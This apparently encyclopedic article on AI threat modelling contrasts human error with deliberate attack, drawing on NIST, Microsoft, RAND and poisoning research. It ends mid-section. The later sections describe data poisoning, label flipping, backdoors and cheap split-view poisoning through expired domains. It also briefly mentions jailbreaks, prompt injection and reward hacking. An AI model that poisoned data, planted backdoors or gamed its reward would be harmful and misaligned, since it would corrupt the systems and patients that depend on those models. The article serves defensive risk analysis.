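# Human Error and Deliberate Attack in Threat Models of the AI Lifecycle

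## Threat models, causes of harm and the stages of an AI system's life

A threat model is a structured account of the sources of possible harm to a system, the routes the harm could take and its effects. Security engineers have long made threat models for computer networks, and companies and governments now make them for AI systems, which have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Some of the harm in a threat model starts with human error and some with deliberate attack. The damage can look the same, but mistakes and attacks call for different forecasts and tests, and often different safeguards. An organisation that runs an AI system therefore has to consider both, from the first plan until it switches the system off.

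### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort chest X-rays. Developers trained the system's model, the part that learns from examples, on old scans that radiologists had labelled "urgent" or "routine". The model now scores every new scan, and the system moves those with high scores to the front of the radiologists' queue. The fear is that a patient with a collapsed lung ends up at the back.

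Much of the vocabulary for describing how that could happen comes from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for government information systems. A *threat source* is whatever starts a harmful event, such as a blackmailer, a tired technician or a failing disk. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, such as a permission that lets every account on the hospital's network change the labels on the training scans. A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. The hospital could restrict the permission, log every change to a label, or have a radiologist look at every scan within a few hours, regardless of its score.

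The open permission is as dangerous when a careless clerk uses it as when a saboteur does, and the definitions cover both cases. NIST defines a threat source as either an intent and a method aimed at a weakness, or a situation that may exploit the weakness by accident. Most vulnerabilities exist because nobody applied a control, whether on purpose or through oversight, or because the control still has some flaw after being applied. An oversight therefore often gives someone else the chance to attack. At the hospital, an administrator forgets in March to close the account of a contractor who has left, and in June the contractor logs in and relabels a few hundred scans. NIST calls such a chain a threat scenario, a series of events ordered in time that may have one source or several. This one has two, an error and an attack, and a threat model must allow for both to describe it fully.

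The guide has to be extended somewhat to fit AI. NIST wrote it for information security, so it covers harms from unauthorised access to information, from its disclosure, alteration or destruction, or from loss of service. The hospital's model can misread a film and miss a collapsed lung without any of these happening.

### Four threat sources and one broken server

NIST sorts threat sources into four types. The first is hostile attack, cyber or physical, by anyone from a lone outsider to a nation-state, including insiders, competitors, suppliers, partners and customers. The second is human error by ordinary users or privileged administrators in their everyday work. NIST divides these errors into errors of omission, such as an administrator forgetting to close an account, and errors of commission, such as a technician loading the wrong file. The third is structural failure, when equipment,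 software, or power and cooling controlled by the organisation fails because of age, exhausted resources or conditions beyond what the designers expected. The fourth is disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control, such as floods, fires and the loss of the public electricity supply.

Some cases do not fit neatly into these categories. NIST's table groups bombing with floods and earthquakes, even though a bomber intends harm, because the category covers events outside the organisation's control. A model that misreads scans from a new type of machine fits structural failure only loosely, since nothing has worn out or run short. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools with little step-by-step direction, can cause harm in ways that fit none of the four categories well.

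The guide's most useful passage is an example in which a provisioning server, a machine that sets up accounts and equipment for the rest of a network, goes offline. NIST lists five possible causes: a denial-of-service attack, in which an outsider floods the machine with traffic; a malicious act by a system administrator; an administrative error; a hardware fault; and a power failure. Users see the same message in all five cases, and nobody can tell the cause from it. The malicious administrator and the mistaken one may even have typed the same command. Finding the cause does not always settle the category, because a power failure is structural if the organisation's own supply unit broke and environmental if the grid went down.

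The same holds for the X-ray system. One Monday it starts to rank scans from the emergency ward too low. Somebody may have tampered with the training data, a technician may have changed the contrast setting on the ward's scanner, or a storage fault may have damaged the model file. Any of these could explain the low rankings, so the hospital has to check access logs, file checksums and the scanner's service record to tell them apart.

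Controls can address an event or its cause. A spare server restores service whichever of the five causes was responsible. A filter that blocks floods of traffic helps against an outside attacker but not against a mistyped command. An organisation with little idea of the likely cause therefore gets more from the spare server. It still needs to think about causes, because an attacker who meets a control may change target, timing or method to get round it (NIST calls this threat shifting), while a hardware fault does not adapt. This is one reason analysts estimate the likelihood of attacks and faults in different ways.

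### Error, attack and misuse

An *error* is a person's act or omission that causes or permits harm without any intention to harm. The act or omission itself can be deliberate. A technician who chooses to skip a calibration check to get home early commits an error because he does not intend to hurt a patient, though he may well deserve a reprimand. An *attack* is a deliberate act against an AI system, its data, its model or the people who run it, such as the contractor's relabeling of scans.

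*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a working AI system to harm others, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing phishing messages. Like an attack, misuse is malicious, but the victim is a third party and the system may be running exactly as its developers built it. A security team that looks only for damage to its own system will find nothing wrong. Misuse often follows an attack. For example, a person may first get round a chatbot's safety restrictions, which is an attack on the system, and then use its output against a third party.

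### The six stages

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, divides a system's life into six stages:

1. *Plan and Design*: the organisation decides what the system is for, writes down its assumptions and works out the legal and ethical limits.
2. *Collect and Process Data*: staff gather, check and clean the data and document its characteristics.
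3. *Build and Use Model*: developers choose or create algorithms and train the model.
4. *Verify and Validate*: testers check, calibrate and interpret the model's output.
5. *Deploy and Use*: the organisation pilots the system, fits it to existing equipment, confirms that it complies with regulations and prepares the people who will work with it.
6. *Operate and Monitor*: operators run the system and keep assessing its output and its effects, intended or not.

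Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, in NIST's abbreviation) takes place throughout the lifecycle, not only in the fourth stage. Retirement has no stage of its own, although an old model and its data can still leak or mislead people after the system is no longer in use.

The stages matter to a threat model because the cause of harm often enters at one stage and the harm appears at another. A wrong label enters the hospital's data in the second stage. If the testers check the model against labels from the same faulty batch, the model passes in the fourth stage. The problem may first show up in a patient in the sixth stage, and by then the people who did the labelling may work somewhere else. The same is true of a label that somebody falsified.

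### How the distinction entered AI policy

Security researchers studied what an adversary could do to an AI model, while safety researchers studied systems that go wrong with no adversary present. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covered both literatures in one document. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, noted that researchers had published more than 200 papers on adversarial failures in two years, far more than working engineers, lawyers or officials could follow. They wanted a common vocabulary, and they tested an early version with Microsoft's own teams, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers who build machine-learning systems work through a threat model before deployment.

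The taxonomy has eleven intentional failures and six unintended ones. In an intentional failure an active adversary tries to subvert the system: to make it misclassify, to extract private training data or to steal the underlying algorithm. In an unintended failure the system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". The six are:

- reward hacking, in which a system earns its programmed reward without doing what its designers wanted;
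- side effects, in which it damages its surroundings on the way to a goal;
- distributional shift, in which conditions change after testing;
- natural adversarial examples, inputs that fool the model although nobody altered them;
- common corruptions, such as fog or noise in an image;
- incomplete testing, in which nobody tried the system under realistic conditions.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each attack breaks the traditional rules of access to a computer, and found that seven of the eleven do not. In those seven, the attacker sends queries just as a legitimate user would, and the harm comes from what the queries contain. In one experiment they cite, researchers copied a credit-scoring model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Older security work treated a break-in as good evidence of an attack and the absence of one as mildly reassuring, and these attacks make that reasoning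 less reliable. Image noise appears on both lists, because noise that an attacker adds to an X-ray can turn a normal reading into an abnormal one, and noise that nobody added on purpose can lower a model's accuracy.

The taxonomy leaves out ordinary human mistakes. It has no entry for a programming bug, a batch of mislabelled scans or a wrong setting, all of which give results that are not even formally correct. Apart from incomplete testing, the unintended failures it lists are cases where a machine behaves badly and nobody in particular is at fault. It also mostly omits misuse. The nearest entry is "reprogramming", in which an attacker makes a model do a job its owner never gave it, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated accounts.

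The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the executive branch, adopted the distinction in its guidance for government. It published a first version in July 2020 and a revised one with its final report of March 2021, which all fifteen commissioners approved. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guidance. It refers readers to the Microsoft and Harvard list for the categories of attack, and fills that list's main gap by naming the faults that can enter any software project: ambiguous requirements, coding errors, inadequate testing and flaws in the development tools. It then covers reward hacking and other failures, and adds the unexpected behaviour that can arise when AI systems built and tested separately start to interact.

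Horvitz and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately search for ways to make a system fail, for both intentional and unintentional failures. For intentional failures, they say testers should attack creatively and persistently. For unintentional ones, testers should work through a thorough list of the conditions the system will meet. But when they tell agencies to keep "threat models", they mean only descriptions of attacks, so an agency that followed the wording could list coding errors as a concern yet exclude them from the model that shapes its design. Their catalogue of unintentional failures also covers only development and machine behaviour, and omits operators who misread a correct output. The division between the two categories is also imperfect, since their advice on unintentional failures includes considering security vulnerabilities in third-party components,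 which is largely a precaution against attackers.

On 29 April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security released guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The announcement (DHS, 2024) refers to three overarching categories of risk, which Security Intelligence reported that the department drew from an analysis of risk assessments across infrastructure sectors. The trade outlet SecurityWeek lists them as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The first category corresponds to misuse, at least where the target is infrastructure. Treating it separately improves on a two-way split because a criminal's AI system can harm a utility that doesn't own one.

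The category of design and implementation failures covers everything the other categories leave out. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it includes oversights in planning, design, deployment or operation, such as poor maintenance, statistical bias, brittle systems and people relying on AI too much or too little. The category therefore includes operators' errors, but it groups brittleness, a property of a model, with over-reliance, a human behaviour, and the remedies for the two have little in common. The list also includes supply chain vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses rather than sources of harm. Either a careless supplier or an intruder could turn one into an incident.

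NIST's own staff have used a shorter division. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024), a presentation to a federal advisory board in March 2024, separates "inherent" from "adversarial" risk. Inherent risk includes unwanted bias, hallucinations (false statements that a model generates as if they were true), implementation flaws in the model and security flaws in the platform that runs it. Adversarial risk consists of deliberate actions by motivated, experienced adversaries who want to disrupt, evade, compromise or abuse the model. A later presentation with the same title (Vassilev, 2025) keeps the two categories but drops bias from the examples, no longer describes the adversaries as experienced, and replaces "abuse" with "misuse". Misuse here means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it, which is close to what most security staff would call an attack.

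Both presentations introduce a NIST catalogue of attacks, and they separate adversarial from inherent risks mainly to leave the latter to other standards, but the boundary is still a problem. The 2024 slides cite 736 crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot since 2019, 17 of them fatal, under a heading about adversarial machine learning, but identify no attacker in any of them. Security flaws in the platform count as inherent, although their main danger is that an adversary will find them. The word "inherent" also implies that the fault lies in the machine, so neither category covers a nurse who accidentally attaches a scan to the wrong patient's record. NIST's 2012 table of threat sources has a row for people who make such mistakes, and it lists users and administrators among them.

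## Estimating the likelihood of errors and of attacks

A hospital can count how often its staff mislabel scans, and next year's figure will probably resemble last year's. It has far fewer cases of sabotage to count, and one person's decision can make the old figure useless. NIST's 2012 guide nevertheless uses the same three steps for both. The assessor estimates how likely an attack is to start, or an accident to occur, within a stated period such as the next year, then estimates how likely the event is to do harm once it has begun, and finally combines the two estimates. The assessor rates the size of the harm separately, afterwards.

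Errors and attacks differ more in the first step than in the second, which is similar for both because it depends largely on the hospital's own weaknesses and controls. If a second radiologist checks every label, few wrong labels reach the model, although a saboteur may know what the second reader tends to miss.

### Rating an attacker and counting errors

For attacks, NIST has the assessor rate the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each from very low to very high.

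*Capability* covers expertise, resources and opportunity, and ranges from an adversary with very little of any of them to one who can sustain several coordinated attacks. At the low end of *intent* is a vandal who wants to deface or disrupt a system and doesn't care who notices. At the high end is an adversary who wants to destroy one of the organisation's core functions and hides only as much as the job requires. *Targeting* ranges from people who may have no particular victim in mind to those who persistently study one organisation, including its key employees and suppliers.

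The contractor who relabelled the hospital's scans would get an uneven profile. He has little money or expertise, but his old account gives him the opportunity, and he has picked this hospital. NIST has no formula for turning such a profile into a likelihood, but it describes three situations in which an assessor should not expect an attack: the adversary lacks the capability and knows it, doesn't expect to achieve anything, or isn't targeting the organisation. A low rating on one factor can therefore outweigh high ratings on the others, so a simple average of the three is a poor guide. Adversaries who lack the capability must also know that they lack it, since an overconfident amateur may still attack and do some damage.

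An error has no intent or targeting to rate. The assessor relies on historical evidence, measurements or other factors, and separately rates how much of the organisation's computing the error would affect, from almost none to almost all. The two likelihood scales share their labels and scores but little else:

| Rating | Score out of 100 | Attack | Error, accident or natural event |
|---|---|---|---|
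| Very high | 96–100 | Adversary almost certain to start it | More than 100 times a year |
| High | 80–95 | Highly likely | 10–100 times a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | Somewhat likely | 1–10 times a year |
| Low | 5–20 | Unlikely | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years |
| Very low | 0–4 | Highly unlikely | Less than once in 10 years |

The column for attacks has no frequencies. An assessor who rates both an attack and an error "high" has judged somebody's plans for the first and, ideally, consulted a log for the second. Ranking them in one list makes the two ratings look more comparable than they are. NIST says in a footnote that these are likelihood scores assigned by assessors from evidence, experience and judgement, not likelihoods in the statistical sense.

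The error scale is also inconsistent. NIST defines each level by either a verbal description or a frequency, so "very high" means either almost certain to occur or occurring more than 100 times a year. But an error that happens at random five times a year on average has a better than 99% chance of happening at least once in the year, which makes it "very high" by the description and "moderate" by the frequency. The frequency is safer to use because it distinguishes between errors that are all nearly certain to happen.

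When there is little evidence about an attacker, NIST lets an organisation assume either that an attack is certain to happen in the foreseeable future or that an attack nobody has observed is unlikely. Two hospitals with identical records could therefore give the same attack opposite ratings. To address this, NIST has assessors write down their assumptions, which at least lets readers see why the ratings differ.

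### Combining the two estimates

NIST suggests five rules for the third step and lets organisations make their own. An assessor can take the higher of the two scores, the lower, the first alone, the second alone, or a weighted average. Suppose an attack is unlikely to start (a score of 2 on NIST's shorter ten-point scale) but highly likely to do harm if it does (8). The five rules then give overall scores of 8, 2, 2, 8 and, with equal weights, 5. Using the second score alone assumes that adversaries will attempt anything that could do harm. This may be sensible for a bank's payment system, but it makes no sense for errors, because people don't look for opportunities to make them.

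NIST also provides a table that combines the two ratings directly, but its results can contradict simple arithmetic. If the hospital's staff mislabel 200 scans a year and a second reader catches all but 3% of them, the likelihood of occurrence is very high, the likelihood of harm is very low, and the combined rating is "low". Yet six wrong labels a year reach the training data, which would count as "moderate" on the error scale. The table can also overstate likelihood. A storage fault that happens once in five years and always does harm is rated low for occurrence and very high for harm, which combine to "moderate". If that word keeps its earlier meaning, the fault would do harm one to ten times a year, which is impossible for a fault that happens once in five years.

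A cleaner version of the calculation starts from a restatement in *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a critique by the FAIR Institute, which promotes numerical risk analysis. For a denial-of-service attack on a website, the critique separates the likelihood of attacks from the chance that an attack takes the site down. If the likelihood is given as a frequency, the two can be multiplied, so twenty attacks a year with a one in four chance of success would cause about five outages a year. The hospital can do the same with its labels. However, the result is only as good as the attack frequency used, and there may be no such figure for a rare, deliberate attack.

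Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises against ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, because an event that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. Microsoft recommends prioritizing risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

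The example shows why errors should be counted in the right unit. A one-in-a-million failure would occur 2,000 times a day in a service with two billion exchanges a day, which would be very high on NIST's scale, but only about once in 20 years at a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year. Microsoft's advice makes more sense for attacks, because a low estimate of their likelihood may reflect only a lack of evidence, and a severe outcome deserves attention anyway.

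### Attackers who respond to controls

NIST's guide describes four forms of threat shifting, which is an adversary's change of plan in response to a control. The adversary may change the timing, for instance by waiting to watch the organisation for longer; choose a less protected target; add people or money; or switch to another weapon or route. At the hospital, a saboteur whose stolen password stops working might wait for a new one, go after a clinic across town, hire a better hacker or bribe someone who labels scans. NIST adds that capable adversaries tend to take the path of least resistance, that their responses aren't always predictable, and that how far they go depends partly on what they expect to gain.

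Attackers may respond to a new control by getting in another way, which makes it harder to forecast from past attacks. A login check that would have stopped eight of last year's ten intrusions will not necessarily stop eight of the next ten. The same check would probably stop most repeats of an honest mistake. Honest people do work round controls, as when nurses share a password to avoid logging in forty times a shift, but they do it to save time, not to reach the weakest point in the system.

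The same safeguards can reduce errors far more than attacks. If bad records can enter the hospital's training data by 100 routes, including scanners, import scripts and manual forms, and errors are spread evenly over them, closing 99 routes stops 99% of the errors. But an attacker who finds the open route gets through every time, so closing the other 99 may have done very little to stop the attack.

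The example assumes that errors are spread evenly across the routes and that the attacker knows which route is open. Errors are seldom spread evenly. If the open route is the emergency ward's scanner, which supplies 40% of the records, then 40% of the errors still get in. The attacker, meanwhile, has to find the open route. With one blind guess, he has the same 1 in 100 chance as an error, but with unlimited guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, he is certain to succeed.

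Alarms on the 99 closed routes greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If he tries the routes in random order, each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing him, and exposure ends the attack, he has about a 10% chance of reaching the open route undetected. The closed routes are therefore a much better defence against attacks when someone watches them, but watching them does not change the likelihood that an error will take the open route.

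Layers of checking are also less effective when they tend to miss the same errors. If two checks each catch 90% of wrong labels and fail independently, the first misses 10% and the second misses a tenth of those, so 1% remain. But two radiologists at the end of the same long shift may overlook the same faint signs. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, 5% remain.

Even the 90% figure is unreliable for an attacker's records, because the hospital measured it on honest mistakes. Suppose both checks are programs that flag a label when it disagrees with the labels on similar-looking scans. An attacker who obtains a copy of the first program can alter a record until it passes, and that record will often pass the second program too. If the second program stops only one in five of these records, 80% get through. A different kind of check, such as comparing each label with the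 radiologist's signed report, helps more than a third similar program because the attacker would have to forge the report separately.

Accidents can also break several safeguards at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) describes an American B-52 that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two others, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Multiplying the four mechanisms' separate failure rates would have given a tiny probability that all of them would fail, but that calculation assumes the failures are independent, and the accident made several of them likely together. A deliberate attacker would do the same, but would look for an event that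 has this effect.

### Methods for finding accidents and attacks

A team has to identify a possible event before it can estimate how likely it is. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group set up by the American non-profit MITRE, builds its process on four questions: what a team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether it did a good job. These questions apply to both accidents and attacks, but most methods for answering the second question suit only one of the two. NIST suggests attack trees for adversaries and, for everything else, fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

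Two common methods for studying how accidents could happen are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Security teams often use attack trees, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems) and STRIDE, which is named for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

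| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts or steps | Ways each can fail, with scores for ranking them | Combinations of failures; harm when every part works |
| STPA | Losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls what | Unsafe control actions and how they could arise | How likely each one is; attackers, unless the team adds them |
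| STRIDE | A diagram of how data moves | Threats at each point, under the six headings | Mistakes and bad outputs that involve no breach |
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal | Routes to the goal, divided into steps | Goals nobody considered; accidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | A description of the AI system | Known techniques that might work against it | New techniques; failures without an adversary |

An FMEA team reviewing the hospital's X-ray system might list "collapsed lung labelled routine" as a failure at the labelling step. It might score this 9 out of 10 for severity, 4 for how often it occurs and 6 for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get 216 and compare that with the results for other failures. The occurrence score is based on experience with honest mistakes, but a saboteur would be willing to choose a failure that almost never occurs by accident. The team could reuse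 its list for attacks by dropping the occurrence score and looking first at failures that are both severe and hard to detect.

STPA treats the model, the queue and the radiologists as a system of control. For each action, the team asks whether harm could follow if the action doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. The team might notice, for example, that the model ranks a collapsed lung correctly but the queue refreshes only every six hours. No part has failed, so an FMEA could easily leave this out. STPA produces no likelihoods, so someone still has to decide which scenarios to spend money on. Engineers have extended STPA to security by including deliberate causes, in a version called STPA-Sec.

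With STRIDE, the team would ask who could log in to the label database as a radiologist, alter a label or deny having altered one. The word "tampering" may remind someone of the careless clerk, but STRIDE doesn't require the team to consider the clerk's mistakes. An attack tree starts with a goal, such as getting a particular patient's scan to the back of the queue, and splits it into alternatives: corrupt the labels, replace the model file or alter the scan. Some branches need several steps together, such as stealing a password and avoiding the weekly log review. If the team puts a cost on each step, it can find the cheapest route, close it and see which route is now cheapest. This makes attack trees the natural tool for analyzing threat shifting.

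ATLAS draws on attacks and research from elsewhere, so it supplies ideas that a hospital's own staff might never have. Ee and colleagues describe such threat-based methods as concerned only with adversaries, and in 2023 they found that ATLAS had too little detail about the most advanced models. They wanted its maintainers to add ways of using AI against other people, which would cover misuse. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticises ATLAS for largely excluding unfairness, unintended behaviour and drift (the loss of accuracy as the world changes after training).

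Combining the FMEA and attack-tree results takes some care. If both teams identify an unlocked label database as a weakness, the case for paying to fix it is stronger than it would be from either team's list alone.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

An organisation that can't estimate how often it will face an attack can still decide how strong an attacker it wants to withstand. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, took this approach for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the model. The report sorts attacks by "operational capacity", which it describes with a rough equivalent in people, time and money:

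| Level | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

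Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The team identified 38 ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. It then proposed five security levels, with preliminary protections for each. The two highest levels mostly concern states. The third includes insiders because authorised access can replace a good deal of money and skill.

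RAND's levels are more concrete than NIST's capability scale. "Significant resources" is vague, but in a test, a security team can try to imitate ten professionals working for several months. However, the RAND scale doesn't estimate how many such groups want the weights or when they will attack. It helps a team consider what would happen if an attacker of a given strength tried, but estimates of how likely an attack is must still come from intelligence agencies and guesswork.

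It also largely assumes that the defender is competent. If an engineer accidentally copies the weights to a public folder, a level 1 attacker can take them even if the company had protected them against level 4 attackers. The likelihood of a successful attack therefore depends partly on how often errors occur, and an organisation that estimates the two separately should adjust its estimate for attacks when it learns something about the frequency of errors.

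Later work has kept the structure. Nevo and colleagues revised the report in June 2024, but the listed changes are only to acknowledgments, formatting and an appendix, which gained an addition. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five levels of attacker to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and identifies 44 ways to attack in nine categories. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. RAND describes this framework as conditional, because it sets out the protection an organisation would probably need against a given level of attacker but leaves the organisation to choose the level.

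For the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for AI data centres, intended to provide security that "could plausibly thwart" the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable institutions. The cautious wording is appropriate. Attackers at this level have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so a defender can't test against everything they might do.

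### The weakness of the frequency data

Some researchers want to estimate AI risks in money. Huwyler proposes a taxonomy of nine domains, including misuse, poisoning, bias, unreliable outputs and drift, with 53 more specific threats. An organisation would estimate how often each relevant threat occurs and what it costs, and a computer would then simulate thousands of possible years by drawing from those estimates. The results show how often losses exceed a given amount, which helps a company decide how much money to set aside or what insurance to buy. This would improve on coloured charts of "high" and "low" risks if the estimates were based on evidence.

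Huwyler supports the taxonomy by sorting 133 incidents reported to the public AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and says all of them fit. Complete coverage is a weak test for nine categories as broad as "misuse" and "unreliable outputs". A better test would be whether two people working separately put the same incident in the same category, but Huwyler reports no such comparison. The paper is also inconsistent. One passage gives the period as 2019 to 2025, the number of specific threats as 52, and the most prevalent failures as unreliable outputs and bias. The results section instead lists misuse first, with 81 incidents (61%), followed by unreliable outputs (27%), and describes the counts for bias as low.

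These percentages can't fill the gap in NIST's first step because they are shares of reported incidents, not yearly rates. To get a rate for X-ray systems, an analyst would need to know how many were running, for how long, and what fraction of their failures anyone reported. Huwyler acknowledges that bias and drift probably look rare because companies seldom disclose them. Victims of deepfake fraud, by contrast, do complain. If reporting differs this much between categories, even their order in the list may be wrong.

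The figures also don't separate errors from attacks. Huwyler's misuse category includes prompt injection, where someone attacks the system by hiding instructions in text that a model reads. It also includes deepfakes, which people make with a system that works normally, and employees using AI tools that their company hasn't approved, often just to finish a report sooner. A company that read "61% misuse" as "61% malicious" could spend its money on the wrong controls.

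The simulation is only as reliable as the estimates put into it. NIST warned in 2012 that numerical assessments are much less rigorous when they contain hidden subjective judgements, and simulating ten thousand years from one expert's guess adds no evidence that the guess is right. It is more honest to run the model with a low, a middle and a high estimate and see whether the decision changes. If the hospital would restrict access to its label database whether it expects sabotage once in five years or once in 200 years, it doesn't need a more precise estimate.

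The hospital can collect better data on errors with little effort. If radiologists reread 500 randomly chosen labels and find ten wrong, the error rate is about 2%, which suggests around 1,000 wrong labels in a set of 50,000. The same check would probably miss a saboteur who had changed the labels on 30 carefully selected scans. Even if it caught one, the hospital would still have to work out that the label had been changed deliberately.

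## Collecting and preparing data

The hospital's training set starts as scans spread across several machines and wards. Somebody has to choose the sources, copy the scans, clean them, label them, set some aside for testing and store the result. People can make mistakes at any of these steps, and attackers can use any of them for *data poisoning*, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns.

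| Step | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Choose sources | Nearly all the scans come from one new machine | A supplier slips doctored scans into a set it sells |
| Copy the data | A dead web link returns an error picture, which a script saves as a scan | Somebody takes over the web address and puts a different picture there |
| Clean the data | A filter leaves patients' names in the corners of images | An attacker designs a record to get past the filter |
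| Label it | A tired radiologist marks a collapsed lung "routine" | An insider changes the labels on chosen scans |
| Set aside a test set | Two copies of one scan land on either side of the split | A developer trains on the test scans to get a better score |
| Store it | A technician loads last year's version | An intruder alters records after the last check |

The accidents do different kinds of damage. A model trained on scans from one new machine may do badly on scans from the twenty-year-old scanner in the emergency ward. Duplicates give some cases too much weight in training, as when an import script copies one scan 400 times. When test scans leak into the training set, the hospital loses its best way to notice other errors, because the model can score well on the test by memorizing the answers.

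Leaving patients' names in the images is an error that may cause harm only if an attacker exploits it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe attacks that recover training data from a finished model, including recognisable faces from a facial recognition system. A mistake in data cleaning could therefore expose a patient years later.

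In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from the US, the UK and New Zealand issued joint guidance on securing AI data. They recommend keeping training and test data apart and searching for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. The guidance lists unintended duplicates, missing documentation and statistical bias under "maliciously modified data", although none of these needs an attacker. A reader who assigned everything under that heading to the security team could leave the honest errors to people with little training in finding them.

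### How often labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings.

Models first predicted the label of every item without having trained on that item, and an algorithm flagged the items whose given labels fitted the predictions worst. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a sample. The team counted an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the given label. On average, the workers confirmed errors in about half of the flagged items they checked. For ImageNet, a widely used collection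 of photographs, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of all the images.

The average is a minimum because nobody checked the items that the algorithm did not flag. But the definition of an error is broad. Most workers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. The other images fitted both labels on offer, fitted neither, or divided the workers. The datasets also contained everyday photographs, reviews and sound clips, so the rate is a poor guide to how often radiologists mislabel X-rays.

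Even a low rate of label errors in a test set can mislead a team choosing between models. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the labellers' habitual mistakes more often than smaller ones did, which raised their scores on the faulty test but lowered their accuracy on corrected labels. If a somewhat higher share of ImageNet's images had been mislabelled, a small model would have beaten a larger one on the corrected labels.

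Their algorithm assumes that the chance of each mistake depends only on what the item really is. This is reasonable for honest errors, since people confuse tigers with cheetahs more often than with CD players, but an attacker need not follow this pattern. Smith and Ingram describe *label flipping*, in which an attacker changes the labels on chosen items to shift the line a model draws between categories. They also cite work in which attackers changed only the labels, not the images, to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

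### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

Many of the largest image collections store captions and web addresses instead of the images themselves, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on one has to download the pictures, perhaps years after the curator first looked at them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between curating a list of images and downloading them. Domain registrations often lapse, so an attacker can buy an expired domain that the list still points to and put new pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who later downloads the dataset gets these instead of the pictures the curator saw, which is why the attack is called *split-view poisoning*. The attacker can't alter the captions,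 but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

According to the joint guidance, an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. Both figures come from Carlini and colleagues. They calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images would cost at most $60 per year at July 2023 domain prices, and earlier research had found that poisoning about that share could be enough. They chose $1,000 as a budget to see how much control it would buy. In their text, they report 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset, but in their table they give minimums from 0.01% to 0.61%.

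The larger sum, $1,000, is better supported as the price of a working attack. The team selected images from a collection of about 400 million whose domains an attacker could have bought for that total. They replaced 1,000 of these images, or 0.00025% of the collection, with poisoned ones in a local copy and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, the model gave the target image the wrong label that the team had chosen. In a second test, the poisoned images made a safety filter treat a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

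The team also bought some of the expired domains and counted visitors, without hosting any poisoned data. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they could have poisoned.

### Editing an encyclopedia just before its snapshot

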